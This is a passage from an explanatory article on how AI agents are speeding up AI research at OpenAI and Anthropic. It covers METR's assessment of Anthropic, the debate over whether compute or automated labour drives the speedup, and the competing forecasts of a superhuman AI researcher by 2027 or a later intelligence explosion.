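If both sacrifices are equally painful, and output follows the formula for an elasticity of 1, then $0.6^a = 0.7^{1-a}$. This gives labour a weight of about 0.41 and compute 0.59. On this reading, researchers think that compute limits them somewhat more than the number of colleagues does, and that agents raise their team's output by about 23%.

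Two survey answers are weak evidence for this conclusion. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report by Anthropic, found that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer questions like these accurately. But the answers about compute and headcount may share the same errors, so the comparison between them is perhaps more reliable than the 23% figure.

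### AI agents as research staff

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly, so the increase can't be attributed to the agents alone.

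Agents' success depends strongly on the task. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents finished research tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 (%) | October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 |

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI cautions that the rise since March doesn't measure better ability alone, because researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If researchers handed over harder work as they gained confidence, the agents improved more than the rise shows.

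Agents have eased some everyday shortages. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had broken, and attendance fell so far in 2026 that one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. This share understates planning's importance because planning needs far fewer words than code, but OpenAI also says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

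Code output is an imperfect measure of progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that agents have more than doubled individual researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. A reader commented that if researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of that work, code output could at most double, however fast coding became. An eightfold rise means that coding depends less on the other work than this, or that much of the new code isn't useful.

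Measuring how agents affect training itself would be more convincing. In one modest early result, the Google DeepMind agent AlphaEvolve found algorithms in 2025 that cut the training time of language models by 1%. The agents of late 2026 are far more capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

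### What sped up Anthropic?

The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining company data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

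*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. That leaves experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

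$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} K^{0.45}.$$

If effective labour and experiment compute both double, progress doubles, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a log scale. After allowing for a likely increase in compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI is responsible for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the chips because agents had made them more useful, one could say that AI caused that part of the speedup too. But separating the effects of agents and chips still helps in predicting future progress. A company can copy a better agent across its offices in a day, but it has to wait for chips, buildings and electricity. If an acceleration needs both better agents and more computing capacity, the wait for capacity will limit it.

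### Why some forecasters expect 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, drew the boldest conclusion from METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they combined METR's two main figures into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI (roughly $2^{0.8}$). Less than three months earlier, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November 2026, even in their most aggressive model.

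They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several methods gave them similar dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
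|---|---|
| Full model, given a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of their own productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

At least two of the methods rely on figures from a single company, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The first result also depends on METR's rough guess of 80%. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half, the speedup due to AI is below $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.4-fold.

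In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they expected growth in both training compute and human research labour to slow, which would slow AI progress before counting any help from AI. Their forecast depends on automation outweighing that slowdown.

An AI with better research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, could partly make up for a shortage of chips by getting more progress out of each experiment. In the earlier example, five of 100 published ideas worked, and together they made training 1.6 times as efficient. If the AI picked 100 ideas of which ten worked, the same number of tests would make training 2.6 times as efficient.

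Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that no obstacle slows progress.

### Why others expect a longer wait

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, thinks something will limit the pace. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. In 2025 he had argued that compute and research effort are complements, so a company could not get an intelligence explosion from a fixed stock of chips.

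Most models of an explosion in AI progress depend mainly on one number, the return to software research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If it is above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, and if it is below 1, the feedback loop dies out. Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

Two possible corrections to those estimates would roughly cancel out. Many of the estimates assume that software efficiency grows threefold a year, which may be too slow. The return is proportional to the logarithm of that rate, so if the true figure is tenfold, the return is about 2.1 times as high. But some advances depend on scale. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a case in which progress would be half as fast with training compute held fixed, which halves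 the return and could very plausibly block an explosion. Applying both corrections to a return of 1.0 gives about 1.05, which is still close to the threshold.

### Data limits as a delay

Forethought is much less worried about data. Researchers can run more experiments without more data, because they can reuse the same text. Software progress also lets them get the same ability from less data, so an explosion driven by software doesn't depend on an ever-growing supply.

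Better data is harder to dismiss, since it may have produced much of the measured software progress. So far, companies have mostly drawn on people's existing work and knowledge, by filtering the web, paying experts for worked solutions, or building training exercises from software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better examples than any it has seen. Forethought thinks it can do this through reinforcement learning or by thinking for longer, but that this will cost more.

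An AI that invents a new technique could also fall back below human level at working with it. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. None of that material will exist for a replacement that an AI has just invented, and today's models learn poorly from a handful of papers.

Forethought answers that these delays lengthen every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose successive steps would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months without data problems. If data problems make each step take 50% longer, the steps take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates.

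The argument depends on the handicap staying the same size. If it compounds, so that the second step takes 2.25 times as long and the third 3.4 times, every step takes 18 months and the acceleration disappears. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, but this can't be checked yet because nobody has observed AI working above the human level across a whole research field.

A shortage of data could also delay the start. Forethought thinks it plausible that companies will struggle to automate research fully because there are plenty of examples of code but few of good research taste. That would weaken Lifland and colleagues' forecast, which depends heavily on taste improving quickly.

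Company records could narrow the disagreement well before 2029. If experiments are the tighter limit, researchers and their agents should be waiting longer for chips, and Anthropic's acceleration should level off unless its experiment compute grows as fast as its agents' work. METR looked for bottlenecks of this kind and found none that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes with regret in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.
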